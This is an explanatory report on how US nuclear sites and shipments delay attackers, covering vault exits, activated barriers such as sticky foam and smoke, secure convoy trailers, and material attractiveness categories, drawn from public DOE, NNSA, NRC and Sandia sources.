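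A door that keeps attackers out must still let workers escape from a fire or a radiation accident. The 2005 manual required exits to meet the National Fire Protection Association's fire code. An emergency-only door could not be accessible from outside the security area or open into a space with greater security. In an emergency, ambulances and fire engines could enter at once, but guards had to watch them continuously in the protected area and inspect them on the way out. If a vehicle could not wait for an inspection, an escort had to go with it until guards could inspect it. Slowing every exit to delay attackers could endanger workers, and the 2025 NNSA slides list the safety of staff and operations among the principles of barrier design.

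Walls may also protect the attackers. The manual warned that an enemy could hide behind vehicle barriers that stand above the ground, and it required that barriers not prevent guards from engaging attackers along any feasible path. A vault presents the same problem on a larger scale, because once attackers hold it, guards may have to fight their way through a narrow entrance against people behind thick walls. In the mock attack at Los Alamos in 2000, guards could not get the attackers out of a building, which suggests how hard such fights can be.

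In the timing model, a longer fight at the vault raises N. The guards in the original example have 8 minutes to spare, so they lose the whole margin if fighting at the vault lengthens the battle from 4 minutes to 12. A wall that adds 5 minutes to both the attackers' work and the guards' fight doesn't improve denial of task. But a well-placed barrier can lower N. The National Nuclear Security Administration's slides recommend using barriers to force attackers onto predictable routes and make them easier to defeat. Planners therefore have to judge a vault together with the guards' fighting positions, because they can't predict from its delay time alone whether the guards will win.

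### How Livermore measures delay

According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, its security analysts test such arrangements by combining three variables (detection, delay and response) into an effectiveness score for the whole system. They assess the highest-risk assets in the most detail, and they must show federal officials that the protection works well enough for the officials to accept the remaining risk.

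Some of the work uses "digital twins", computer models of actual buildings. Analysts simulate attacks on these models, based on the design basis threat, and compare combinations of sensors, barriers and guards. They can then see whether another barrier changes the outcome of the attack or only adds minutes where the guards already had enough time.

As part of their work on barriers, the laboratory's explosives specialists model the blast from a vehicle bomb to calculate how far from a building a barrier must stop the vehicle. More detailed models take the building's materials into account, which gives a more realistic distance than drawing a circle on a map.

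The analysts then check the models against performance tests. They test the systems routinely, and in periodic major exercises staff carry out the entire plan against a mock attack. Daniel Meachum, who leads the group, said that testing ensures "the data used in the analyses are accurate" and that the systems work as well as the assessments assume. This matters particularly for the dwell time, W, because an optimistic estimate can make a failing defence look sound.

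When several designs are good enough, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory considers their cost and their effect on its work. The laboratory published no delay times or effectiveness scores. Its examples of delay barriers were fences, concertina wire and concrete vehicle barriers, which slow attackers before they reach a vault. Its account explains how analysts can estimate and test delay, but outsiders can't use it to judge how many minutes any vault or container would add.

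## How do activated barriers work, and what can go wrong with them?

An activated barrier stays inactive during normal operations and deploys when an attack begins. It can be a foam, smoke, a slippery liquid or a pop-up obstacle. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, has worked on such barriers since the 1970s, at first to protect nuclear material. *Advanced Reactor Safeguards and Security* (Thompson and Youchison, 2024), a Sandia report for companies that design new reactors, calls them active delay systems.

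Activated barriers suit denial of task because they can lengthen the dwell time without slowing daily work. A permanent obstacle around a workbench would hinder workers whenever material is out of its vault, but a foam dispenser above the bench stays out of their way until it releases foam.

Thompson and Youchison recommend concentrating delay close to the target for maximum benefit. Attackers may have several routes into a building, but all of them end at the target, so a barrier there works whichever route they choose. The outer sensors will also have had time to raise the alarm by the time attackers reach it.

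A heavy container mostly hinders people who want to carry material away, but foam can also hinder people who plan to use it where it is. This may be why the Department of Energy's 2005 manual required activated barriers at every "denial" target where attackers might assemble an improvised nuclear device or a device to scatter radioactive material.

Activated barriers add little delay on their own. They make a difficult task harder, so they work best with a wall, lock or container that attackers must defeat. As a hypothetical example, if smoke doubled the time any task takes, breaking into a locked container would take 20 minutes instead of 10, but picking an item off an open shelf would take one minute instead of 30 seconds.

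### Foams

Peter Rand of Sandia developed sticky foam in the late 1970s. *Sticky Foam Technology for Less-Than-Lethal Force Situations* (Goolsby, 1994) describes it as a mixture of rubbers, resins, oils and fire retardants, stored under pressure in a single container. On release it expands to more than 30 times its stored volume, and it grows stronger as people pull at it. It hides the target, slows movement and clings to hands and tools, so even switching tools is difficult. Thompson and Youchison rate its effectiveness as low to moderate by itself and high when the attackers' task needs dexterity.

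Sandia's published tests of sticky foam on people concerned its use in prisons. In April 1994, seven volunteers in protective gear acted out fights and other disturbances in a mock cell and day room. Foam that landed on a person without also reaching the floor or a wall slowed him somewhat but did not hold him. The volunteers playing officers always needed some physical force to subdue a single inmate, and the foam made fights among several inmates harder to control. Goolsby's results count against using sticky foam to immobilize people, but they are weak evidence about its usual purpose at a nuclear site, which is to make a container harder to work on. Thompson and Youchison write that past tests proved foams effective for delay, but they give no delay times.

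Rigid foam starts as one or more liquids that react and set into a hard, porous solid. An attack may be over before the foam sets completely, but half-set foam can still hide a target and make it sticky or slippery. Some rigid foams give off noxious fumes or a lot of heat as they set.

Aqueous foam is a mass of soapy bubbles made by blowing air through a wet screen. It was first used in England in the 1920s to fight coal mine fires. When it fills a room, people inside can't see and have trouble moving. *Materials Applications for Non-Lethal* (Scott and Goolsby, 1999) reported that fresh foam also absorbs about 7 to 10 decibels of sound per foot, which could make it harder for attackers to coordinate. Sandia had installed such systems in American embassies to slow mobs and keep them from starting fires.

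Aqueous foam has to be contained because it flows down halls and stairwells. It also doesn't last. When Scott and Goolsby filled a mock prison cell with a foam made for that purpose, about 60 percent of the liquid drained out within 10 minutes. Thompson and Youchison rate the delay from aqueous foam alone as minimal. It helps more where attackers have to find their way or do fine work.

Foams are more practical than other materials because a small container can produce a large volume, according to Rand (1997) in *Foams for barriers and nonlethal weapons*. Filling a room of 50 cubic metres takes 125 litres of liquid with an aqueous foam that expands 400 times, a typical ratio for security, but about 1,700 litres with a sticky foam that expands 30 times. So it makes sense for a site to fill rooms with aqueous foam and save sticky foam for the target itself.

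### Smoke, liquids and mechanical barriers

Smokes and fogs, which security planners call obscurants, work by blocking sight. They hinder attackers who have to read a combination dial, cross a crowded room or find one part of a complicated structure, but are much less useful against simple tasks. The Department of Energy's 1997 draft manual listed "cold smoke" as an example but did not describe it. Commercial foggers heat a liquid such as propylene glycol, as machines at concerts do. The fog leaves a film that is usually easy to clean, but the heater must either stay on all the time or warm up after the alarm. Pyrotechnic smoke, made by burning a chemical mixture, appears quickly but can be harmful to breathe and corrosive to equipment.

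Speed matters because smoke that thickens after the attackers have finished is useless. In its 2005 manual, the department therefore told sites to weigh an obscurant's density against its deployment time. It also told them to evaluate each dispensable material individually.

Dispensable liquids are either slippery, which makes it harder to climb stairs or grip a knob, or sticky, which makes it harder to handle tools. Thompson and Youchison consider sticky liquids less effective than sticky foam because the liquids don't fill a volume.

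Mechanical barriers block movement directly. The 1997 draft listed pop-up barriers alongside sticky foam, and the National Nuclear Security Administration's 2025 slides include active vehicle barriers, which force attackers to travel on foot. Mechanical barriers leave no chemicals to clean up, and staff can presumably test them by deploying and resetting them. Designers must also plan for power cuts. The department's 2005 manual, for example, required motorized perimeter gates to work by hand during an outage.

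### From sensor to release

Most activated barriers work only if five steps succeed. A sensor detects the attackers, an operator confirms that the alarm is real, someone decides to release the barrier, the command reaches the dispenser, and the dispenser works. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed in only about 90 percent of attacks (0.98⁵).

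How much a failed release matters depends on what is left without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the guards win in time in 95 percent of attacks when the foam works, but in only 40 percent when it doesn't. With a chain that works 90 percent of the time, they succeed in:

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 40% = 89.5% of attacks

Adding a second, independent foam system of the same quality raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent, and the overall result to about 94.5 percent. A stronger container could also help by raising the 40 percent. Thompson and Youchison recommend either independent backups or a site that meets its minimum level of protection even if the active system fails.

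A backup helps less if one fault, such as damage to a shared cable, can disable both systems. The 2005 manual required sites to protect controls and dispensers from tampering and to keep them in different places, so a person who reaches one doesn't automatically have access to the other.

Some sticky foam doors work without a sensor, operator or command cable, so less can fail. Smart Cities Dive describes steel doors with pressurized containers of foam built into them. An attacker who tries to break through the door ruptures a container, and the foam bursts out. The foam protects only that door, and nobody can hold it back if an accident ruptures a container.

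### Who decides to release it

The opposite error is releasing the barrier when there is no attack. A site can make this rarer by requiring two operators to agree, but that rule also makes them more likely to fail to release it during a real attack. Suppose each operator would wrongly approve a release in 1 percent of false alarms and wrongly withhold it in 5 percent of real attacks, and that 20 false alarms reach them each year.

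| Rule | Release in a false alarm | Average time between false releases | No release in a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator decides | 1% | 5 years | 5% |
| Either of two can release | 1.99% | 2.5 years | 0.25% |
| Both must agree | 0.01% | 500 years | 9.75% |

The table assumes that operators make mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same blurred camera image will often make the same mistake, so a second person helps less than the table shows. Waiting for the second person also takes time.

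How a barrier should be triggered depends on how much harm a false release would do. Thompson and Youchison would let an automatic system trigger a fogger in a room with smooth surfaces and no critical equipment. They suggest involving a person in the decision to release irritants, or smoke that would be dangerous or expensive to clean up. For sticky foam, they call for an extremely reliable control system. They recommend two-person control for any system whose release could be costly or greatly affect the site's security. Two-person control also prevents a single insider from switching the system off.

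This tradeoff is most severe for remotely operated weapons, which Thompson and Youchison discuss alongside foams and smokes. Workers need to see that the weapons are in a safe state, and an alarm with a mandatory delay before arming would protect them further. But the delay could keep the weapons from working in a real attack.

### Wiring and power

Because the barrier waits for a command, a person who tampers with the wiring can block a release without going near the dispenser. They could also send a false signal to trigger one, as a nuisance or as part of a larger attack. Thompson and Youchison prefer wired systems that are controlled from within the site and have no connection to outside networks. Line monitoring, which alerts staff when someone interferes with a cable, protects against insiders. Wireless equipment is cheaper to install, but it is easier to jam or take over, and its makers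 may stop issuing security updates within a few years.

The Department of Energy's 2005 manual took a similar approach to the alarms that come before a release. For Category I and II material, sites had to use a wired link as the primary path for alarms and could use radio links only in emergencies and temporary situations, for at most 7 days at a time and 21 days a year. If the main power supply failed, detection systems had to switch automatically to backup power that could run them for at least 8 hours, and the alarm stations had to receive a warning. These rules were written for detection equipment, but a dispenser triggered by an alarm depends on that equipment.

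The public can't see how sites connected the two. The record of the Department of Energy's manual, *DOE M 470.4-2 Chg 1, Physical Protection* (2005), shows that the department withheld the section on alarm management and control because it contained controlled nuclear information.

### Danger to people in the room

Sticky foam can suffocate someone if it covers the face. Goolsby called this the foam dispenser's greatest liability, and said that Sandia still had to demonstrate an emergency procedure for clearing the eyes, nose and mouth quickly. A toxicity review found the foam's chemicals essentially non-hazardous in normal use, though repeated contact could irritate the skin.

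Aqueous foam is safer to breathe in, as far as anyone has tested. *Aqueous foam toxicology evaluation and hazard review* (Archuleta, 1995) examined a version that Sandia was developing for prisons. Its soap is of a kind common in shampoo, and Archuleta expected no significant poisoning even after long exposure. In another Sandia study, Scott and Goolsby used a breathing machine to estimate how much foam a person might inhale. They reported a maximum of 17.5 millilitres of liquid in an hour, almost all of it in the first few breaths. The danger threshold for a type of pneumonia was 25 millilitres, but that figure came from research on dogs, and the risk is higher for people who are drunk or having a seizure. Scott and Goolsby still thought that tests on human volunteers should come next.

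Even with these measures, workers trapped in a foam-filled room may not find the exit. A site can reduce the risk by keeping dispensers away from where people usually work, but those areas may include the places where material is out of its vault and most needs the extra delay. It can also use a weaker material, such as a sticky liquid, which is less likely than sticky foam to block someone's breathing but delays attackers less.

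### Clean-up and lost production

Sticky foam gets into cracks and takes a long time to remove. Aqueous foam is usually easy to clean up, but in a contaminated room it can spread the contamination. Cleaning up smoke or fog in such a room produces radioactive waste, and work there would probably have to stop until the clean-up was finished.

Few people would object to the cost of cleaning up after a real attack on Category I material. The objection is to cleaning up after false releases, so how serious it is depends on how often they happen. Even a very expensive clean-up may be acceptable if there is one false release every 500 years, but the plant's managers would probably want the system removed if it happened every two and a half years.

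### Ageing chemicals and equipment

A dispenser may sit unused for decades before a site needs it. Goolsby said sticky foam was highly stable in storage, but Thompson and Youchison warn that it can separate unless someone mixes it regularly, and that some dispensed materials have a limited shelf life. Staff can test the sensors, wiring and valves separately, but a complete test means releasing the material and cleaning it up. Few sites will do that often, so they will be unsure how likely the system is to fail, and the 90 percent in the calculation above would be largely a guess.

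Materials can also become unavailable. The sticky foam that Goolsby tested contained Freon-12, a gas that damages the ozone layer. By 1997 Rand was reporting a switch to environmentally friendly solvents, along with foams of very low toxicity and a non-flammable version based on silicone. In 2024 Thompson and Youchison wrote that sticky foam might need new research to find readily available ingredients. Control equipment has a similar problem. A power plant can outlast the company that supports its software, and one missing part can force a site to replace much of the system. Thompson and Youchison suggest keeping spare parts and avoiding proprietary equipment.

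### Getting in the guards' way

Smoke hides the target from the attackers, but it also hides the attackers from the guards, and irritants can affect both sides. This matters more for denial of task than for denial of access, because the guards may have to enter the room and retake it. As with a vault's thick walls, a longer fight to retake the room can cancel out the delay the barrier added.

Thompson and Youchison advise releasing sticky foam only where it won't affect the guards' movements. Guards could also hold the exits and wait for the air to clear, but this works only against thieves, because they still have to leave.

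### Use since 2001

Sticky foam came back into use after the September 2001 attacks, according to American City & County's *Stuck on Security*. The Department of Energy expected larger groups of attackers but could not afford enough extra guards, so it installed foam at several sites to give the existing guards more time. Gary Batte, a security analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, said the foam provided "an extremely long time delay". The article's other expert, Ronald Timm, had a commercial interest in the technology because the company he ran made and installed foam-filled doors. Neither man would disclose how many sites had the foam.

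Public documents do not show clearly how many of these systems remain. The 2005 requirement for activated barriers is in a manual that the Department of Energy has since archived. The department's Order 470.7 leaves barriers to local plans, so one site could keep its foam while another replaced it with thicker walls or more guards.

Recent public accounts of security spending mostly cover equipment other than activated barriers. For example, Sandia National Laboratories helped build a new perimeter detection system and entry building at Y-12, a uranium site in Tennessee, which allowed the site to shrink its protected area by about 70 acres.

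Thompson and Youchison treat active systems as one of several options for new reactors, and expect larger savings from designing the building with security in mind. Adding power and communication lines to a finished plant is very expensive, and more so once the plant is running. They suggest laying spare lines or empty conduit during construction so that an operator can install active barriers later if the threat grows.

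## How is a nuclear shipment protected when there is no perimeter?

When nuclear weapons or material leave a site by road, they lose the protection of its fence, outer sensors and vault. A convoy can include armed guards and a trailer that is hard to open, but it can't bring the controlled ground around a vault, where sensors can detect intruders before they reach the building.

### Why roads favour denial of task

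On a public road, strangers drive within a few metres of the cargo all day, and the guards can't treat each of them as an intruder. The guards may not recognize an attack until it has begun, so the time from the alarm until attackers reach the target (A in the timing model for vaults) could be close to zero. The guards would then have to rely mostly on the dwell time, which depends on the vehicle and its cargo.

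Attackers also choose where to fight a convoy, and would presumably pick a stretch of road where help is far away. Guards at a site can prepare positions around the one building they defend, but a convoy may have to fight anywhere along hundreds of miles of road.

Recapture is also harder because a stolen truck is already on the road, while thieves at a site still have to get past the fence. At 60 miles an hour, a truck that left ten minutes ago could be anywhere within 10 miles, an area of up to about 310 square miles. After half an hour, it could be anywhere in an area of up to about 2,800 square miles.

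Convoys have some advantages over buildings. Attackers have to find out when and where a truck will travel, whereas a vault stays in the same place for decades. The escorts travel with the cargo, so they can start fighting almost at once. The escorts can also try to keep attackers away from the trailer, which is a limited form of denial of access. If they fail, the trailer has to resist the attackers until someone defeats them.

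### The Office of Secure Transportation

In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration's Office of Secure Transportation moves nuclear weapons, their components and special nuclear material among Department of Energy sites and between those sites and military bases, according to GAO. The department's budget request, *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, describes the vehicles as highly modified tractor-trailers escorted by federal agents. The agents are armed and lead the response in an emergency.

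According to NNSA's archived web page *Secure Transportation*, a control centre in Albuquerque, New Mexico, monitors the convoys' status and location and keeps in contact with them around the clock.

The same page describes agents as trained to "defend, recapture, and recover" nuclear materials. These duties resemble the fallback plans at fixed sites, but it is unclear from this description whether agents must keep attackers from touching the cargo or only from taking it. GAO's outline of the 2003 threat policy, which called for denial of task against weapon theft, included no separate strategy for convoys.

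Less dangerous material can travel with less protection. Under the Department of Energy's 1997 draft manual, Category I and II shipments between sites had to use the government's secure transport system. Unclassified Category III material could go by commercial truck or train, in a locked and sealed compartment, with escorts who checked in periodically with an operator who could call the local police. For unclassified Category IV material, the shipper mainly had to be able to find out within 24 hours where a shipment had gone missing.

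The Department of Energy reports that the secure transport system has not lost any cargo or released any radiation on a shipment since 1974. This record is strong evidence that the system can handle routine operations and road accidents, but much weaker evidence that it can stop an attack, because the department does not report any attack that the agents had to defeat.

### Rules for licensed shipments

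Private companies that ship nuclear material follow the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear facilities. The rules are in *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* (2024), Part 73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The strictest transport rules apply to 5,000 grams or more of "strategic" special nuclear material, as calculated with the commission's formula.

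Part 73 has its own unclassified design basis threat. Like the Department of Energy's 2003 edition, it describes trained attackers who are willing to die. They may attack in several groups and carry equipment for breaking into the transporter or its containers. A shipper therefore can't assume escorts will keep every attacker away from the vehicle.

Section 73.25 requires shippers to restrict activity near the vehicle and keep people from entering it or removing the material. They must also have a response force that engages attackers and delays them until local police arrive. This last requirement is close to denial of task, since the escorts can succeed by delaying the attackers without defeating them alone.

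Section 73.26 covers equipment and procedures, and one option it gives for road shipments is a specially designed truck. The truck must have a means of immobilizing either the whole vehicle or the part that carries the cargo, and it must deter people from breaking into the cargo compartment. Immobilization stops thieves from driving the cargo to a workshop and opening the compartment there, but it does little if they can quickly unload the truck where it stands.

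These rules are useful because they describe publicly what a secure vehicle has to do, whereas the Office of Secure Transportation keeps most of its design details secret. The rules do not govern the office's own convoys.

### From driving away to unloading

Immobilizing the vehicle stops attackers who have beaten the escorts from simply driving it away. They have to open the cargo compartment, free the cargo, move it to another vehicle and leave.

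Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers take control of a truck and need 2 minutes to drive it away. Outside responders arrive after 20 minutes and would need 5 more to defeat the attackers, but by then the truck would have been gone for 23 minutes. If the truck can't move and unloading the cargo takes 30 minutes, the responders win with 5 minutes to spare. But if the responders take 40 minutes to arrive, the thieves leave with the cargo 10 minutes before they get there.

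The benefit of immobilizing the truck also depends on how often the escorts lose. Suppose they defeat the attackers by themselves in 80 percent of attacks. In the other 20 percent, outside help stops the theft 60 percent of the time if the truck is immobilized, and never if the thieves can drive it away.

| Truck | Outside help | Attacks in which the defence succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Can drive away | On its way | 80% |
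| Immobilized | None | 80% |
| Immobilized | On its way | 92% (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60) |

In this example, immobilization and outside help add protection only when combined. In a real attack, immobilization might also give surviving escorts time to regroup and respond themselves.

Help can come only if someone outside the convoy knows that it is under attack and where it is, so the vehicle's position reports matter as much as its locks. Responders also have to know what to do when they arrive, and the Department of Energy budgets for regular contact with state and local police. If the attackers drive away, position reports could make the search area much smaller, as long as the equipment keeps working.

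A serious drawback of immobilization is that the convoy can no longer escape. If the driver still has a way out of an ambush, the safest choice may be to keep going. Immobilizing the truck too early leaves it where the attackers want it, while waiting too long may let them take it. A false activation could leave a nuclear weapon stranded on a highway. Operators face the same tradeoff with foam or smoke in a building, but here the people deciding may be under fire.

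An immobilized truck, like a heavy container, does little to stop attackers who want to damage the cargo or scatter radioactive material on the spot. The cargo compartment then has to delay them, unless the weapon itself has features that make it unusable.

### Three generations of trailer

The government's first purpose-built vehicle was the Safe-Secure Trailer. Its successor, the SafeGuards Transporter, is in use today, and the Mobile Guardian Transporter is due to replace it. The Kansas City National Security Campus, which will build the new trailer, describes the current one as "vault-like" in *New Mexico Operations partners with Sandia Labs on critical secure transportation mission*. The new trailer looks unassuming from the outside but has features to prevent people from removing the cargo.

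The budget request mentions an "active delay system" for the new trailer but doesn't describe it. Thompson and Youchison used a similar term for foams, smokes and other activated barriers, so the trailer may have something of the kind. There is more reason to use such barriers on a trailer than in a building, because a loaded trailer has to stay light enough for its tractor, the roads and the bridges, while a vault's walls can be as thick as the ground will support.

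The trailer also has to protect its cargo in crashes, which are a much more common danger than ambushes. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the new trailer, ran a side-impact crash test on one prototype in 2020. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia conducts next-level test for secure transportation vehicle* (2026) describes the second and final full-scale test, in the fall of 2025, in which rockets drove a trailer loaded with mock nuclear weapons head-on into a barrier. Nearly 500 data channels recorded acceleration, strain, force and temperature, and about three dozen cameras filmed the impact.

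The test was meant to show that the cargo would stay secure and not endanger people nearby. James Dykes, the test director, said that the team had met all its objectives, including the planned crash speed and the data collection. His statement shows that the test ran well but not how the trailer performed, and engineers were still analyzing the data. They planned to use the data to check their computer models, which could then simulate many other crashes.

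Even a perfect crash result would be weak evidence of how well the vehicle resists an attack, because a crash lasts moments and attackers can keep working at a door. Crash safety and theft protection can also conflict. A compartment that keeps thieves out can delay firefighters after an accident, so the agents need a way to let emergency crews in without making theft easier. However, the budget includes stronger cargo restraints, which hold a weapon in place during a crash and could also slow a thief trying to unload it.

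### Cost and schedule

The Department of Energy plans to complete the first production unit of the Mobile Guardian Transporter in fiscal year 2029, which begins in October 2028. The Kansas City National Security Campus gives 2029 as the date for full-rate production, which would leave little time after the first trailer is finished. The department expects a phased replacement, and its plans for fiscal year 2027 include two training trailers and work on a first block of four operational ones.

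| Fiscal year | Mobile Guardian Transporter | All secure transportation |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $103.6 million | $354.2 million |
| 2026, enacted | $130.5 million | $448.8 million |
| 2027, requested | $195.8 million | $587.1 million |

Congress provided about $862 million for the new trailer through fiscal year 2026, and the department plans to bring the total to $1.87 billion by the end of fiscal year 2031. That total may leave out part of the fleet's cost, because production could continue after 2031. The budget also doesn't include the number of trailers the department will buy, so outsiders can't calculate a price per trailer.

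The old trailers have to keep running until the new ones arrive, so the department is paying for major repairs, critical spare parts and replacement power plants. The New Mexico operation that will produce the new trailers is also refurbishing the old ones, so a delay in one job could affect the other. The aircraft are ageing too, and the request includes $64 million to replace a Boeing 737-400 that the department describes as about 40 years old.

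### Agents and their workload

A trailer can only delay attackers until people respond, so the office's staffing matters as much as its vehicles. The fiscal year 2027 request would fund 506 full-time federal positions. That number includes pilots, emergency managers and support staff as well as agents, and the department does not publish how many agents accompany a convoy.

The department acknowledges that it struggles to hire and retain enough agents to keep up with turnover. Early in fiscal year 2026, officials approved a 10 percent salary supplement and a separate 3.8 percent raise for law enforcement officers. Even so, the request for salaries and benefits fell from $115.2 million to $109.2 million, while the number of positions rose by four. The average cost per position would fall by about 6 percent. The department explains that it is replacing experienced staff with a larger number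 of lower-paid junior staff. More agents may ease the workload, but newer agents have had less practice at a job that requires recognizing an ambush in ordinary traffic.

Workload is an old problem for the office. In April 1995, the department's internal auditors found that its couriers, as the agents were then known, received too much overtime and spent too much time unproductively. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Transportation Safeguards Division Courier Work Schedules and Escort Vehicle Replacements* (1998) traced both problems to a traditional work schedule that did not suit the job. Long trips don't fit into eight-hour days, and couriers may have had little to do between trips. The auditors had recommended a schedule that better fit the work.

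Demand for shipments can also change faster than the office can train people. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Office of Secure Transportation Capabilities* (2012) reported that the transportation office expected its workload to grow through 2019. The government is now modernizing several types of warhead at once, and each programme depends on the same convoys to move its weapons and parts.

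Agents now have to watch for drones too. The Department of Energy wants two prototype vehicles that can counter drones while a convoy is moving, and Exchange Monitor's *Kratos wins $156M NNSA contract for mobile counter-drone platforms* reports a contract for such systems. One of a convoy's few advantages over a building is that attackers have to find it first, and a drone could weaken that advantage by letting them follow the convoy from a distance.

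The agents practise with mock attacks, and analysts run computer simulations of combat. Officials do not publish the results, how long a trailer can keep attackers out, or how soon help would reach a remote road, so an outsider cannot calculate whether a convoy can deny the task.

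## Can the material itself make theft less useful?

Vaults, foams and trailers slow attackers before they get away, and the material itself can slow them afterwards. If thieves have to process it for months before they can make an explosive, the theft alone gains them little, much as an encrypted file is of little use without its key. Security planners say that such material has low attractiveness.

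Thieves need longer to turn less attractive material into something usable, which gives the authorities more time to find it after it leaves the site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that searchers have a 2 percent chance of finding stolen material on any given day. They would find it in time after about 13 percent of thefts if processing took a week (1 − 0.98⁷), and after about 84 percent if it took 90 days. In practice, the daily chance would probably fall as leads ran out.

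Dilution can also lengthen the attack. If plutonium makes up only a tenth of a mixture, thieves must carry ten times the weight to get the same amount, which adds to the dwell time unless they can bring a vehicle.

### Attractiveness levels and categories

The Department of Energy sorts nuclear material into five attractiveness levels, from A to E, and uses the level and the quantity to decide the category of protection. The thresholds below come from its Order 470.7. The uranium column counts only uranium-235, the isotope that makes enriched uranium useful in weapons.

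| Level | Examples | Plutonium or uranium-233 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assembled weapons and test devices | Category I in any quantity | Category I in any quantity |
| B | Major weapon components, recastable metal | Category I from 2 kg | Category I from 5 kg |
| C | Oxides, stronger solutions, fuel elements | Category I from 6 kg | Category I from 20 kg |
| D | Weaker solutions, residues that need extensive reprocessing | At most Category II, from 16 kg | At most Category II, from 50 kg |
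| E | Highly irradiated forms, very weak solutions, uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | At most Category IV | At most Category IV |

Two kilograms of plutonium metal therefore fall in the same category as six kilograms of plutonium in an oxide. The biggest change comes between levels C and D, because no quantity of level D material reaches Category I by itself. A site with a tonne of plutonium in level D residues could treat it as Category II, which needs less protection. This difference gives operators a strong financial reason to dilute material or to argue that it belongs in a lower level.

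### Roll-up

A system based on quantity has to allow for roll-up, in which thieves combine several small lots into a higher category.

Suppose one building holds 1 kg of plutonium metal (level B) and another holds 4 kg of plutonium in oxide (level C). Each lot is in Category II. To add them together, the order counts level B material at its full weight and level C plutonium at one third:

1 × 1 + 4 × ⅓ = 2.33 kg

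That is more than the 2 kg threshold for level B, so thieves who took both lots would have a Category I quantity. The order has no such factor for level D.

Under Order 470.7, whether roll-up is credible depends on the site's threat results and on the material. The designated federal official decides which arrangements of material need an analysis, which scenarios it must cover and how rigorous it must be. The Department of Energy's 1997 draft manual limited the check for roll-up to locations within the same protected area, but the new order does not repeat that limit.

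The order lets offices outside the National Nuclear Security Administration assume different numbers of attackers. As a result, two of their sites with identical stocks could reach different conclusions about roll-up, and one could end up with much weaker protection.

### The figure of merit

The five levels rely on descriptions such as "high-grade". In *The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2009), Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues at three US national laboratories developed a numerical score called a figure of merit. The Department of Energy had asked for the study to find out whether new methods of reprocessing, the chemical separation of used reactor fuel, would yield products unattractive to thieves and states.

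The score combines a material's bare critical mass, the heat it gives off and the radiation dose it delivers to people nearby. The bare critical mass is the smallest amount of the metal that can sustain a chain reaction with nothing around it. An increase in any of the three lowers the score.

| Figure of merit | Usefulness in a weapon | Attractiveness | Approximate Department of Energy level |
|---|---|---|---|
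| Above 2 | Preferred | High | B |
| 1 to 2 | Attractive | Medium | C |
| 0 to 1 | Unattractive | Low | D |
| Below 0 | Unattractive | Very low | E |

The most important threshold is a score of 1. Bathke and colleagues tied the score to accepted standards, such as the 20 percent enrichment limit that separates low-enriched from highly enriched uranium. They stressed that a weapon builder might prefer a material that scores 2.5 to one that scores 1.5 but could make an effective weapon from either, so they did not accept that preference as a reason to protect the lower-scoring material less.

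In their best-known finding, Bathke and colleagues gave reactor-grade plutonium, the kind in used fuel from ordinary power reactors, a high attractiveness rating if the fuel had spent a short time in the reactor, and a medium rating if it had been there longer and produced more energy. Some people had considered this plutonium useless for weapons.

They traced the misconception to neutrons that the plutonium emits spontaneously, which make a high yield less certain. A second version of their score included a penalty for these neutrons, which lowered reactor-grade plutonium to low attractiveness. But that version fits only a relatively unadvanced state that insists on a reliably high yield. A terrorist group would be satisfied with any nuclear yield, since even a poor one would usually far exceed that of conventional explosives. They therefore recommended using the version without the penalty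 to make decisions about physical protection.

The new reprocessing methods did not solve the problem either. Some would leave plutonium mixed with neptunium, another heavy element, and the mixture scored the same as plutonium alone. Leaving in other heavy elements as well lowered the score, but not below 1. Some mixtures also became more attractive with age, because the elements that produced most of the heat decayed. A rating that is right when material goes into storage may therefore be too low twenty years later.

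Weapons experts at Los Alamos and Livermore reviewed the score and agreed that it captured the main factors as well as an unclassified formula could. But it doesn't measure how hard a material is to steal or how long thieves would need to purify it. The team scored plutonium diluted with uranium without accounting for later purification, so a low score for a diluted material is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

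### Diluting uranium

Dilution works best for highly enriched uranium. In a process called down-blending, operators mix it with uranium that contains little uranium-235 until the enrichment is low. Both ingredients are the same element, so chemical purification can't separate them. Thieves would have to enrich the mixture, which takes an industrial effort they are very unlikely to manage. For this reason, Bathke and colleagues made an exception for down-blended uranium when they warned that purification could make most diluted materials attractive again.

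Down-blending also yields a product that companies can sell. According to ExchangeMonitor, two American plants, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, turned highly enriched uranium into fuel for commercial reactors. Until the blending is finished, though, those plants hold material that needs Category I protection.

### Mixing plutonium for disposal

No equally good method exists for plutonium. In principle, an operator could blend in plutonium-238, which gives off intense heat, but Bathke and colleagues calculated that this would take so much that nobody had identified a sustainable source. In practice, operators have to mix plutonium with other elements, which chemists can separate out.

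In 1994 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed that disposal should make surplus weapons plutonium roughly as hard to recover for weapons as the plutonium in used fuel from commercial reactors. This goal is known as the spent fuel standard. The committee reasoned that the world already had far more plutonium in used fuel, and that this stock was growing. Spending heavily to make the weapons plutonium even harder to recover would bring little benefit while the larger stock remained unchanged.

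The standard combines several obstacles. A used fuel assembly is large, heavy and intensely radioactive, and plutonium makes up only a small part of it. Operators can meet the standard by using the plutonium as reactor fuel. They can also try to meet it by sealing the plutonium in glass with highly radioactive waste.

The United States later chose a cheaper method called "dilute and dispose", in which workers mix plutonium with an inert material and bury it deep in a salt formation in New Mexico. The mixture lacks the radiation of used fuel, so its protection from theft comes from dilution and, after burial, from depth. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to halt most of that programme and offer the plutonium for use as reactor fuel. Reactor use could eventually produce the kind of used fuel the committee had in mind, but companies would first have to handle, ship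 and store plutonium in a form more attractive to thieves.

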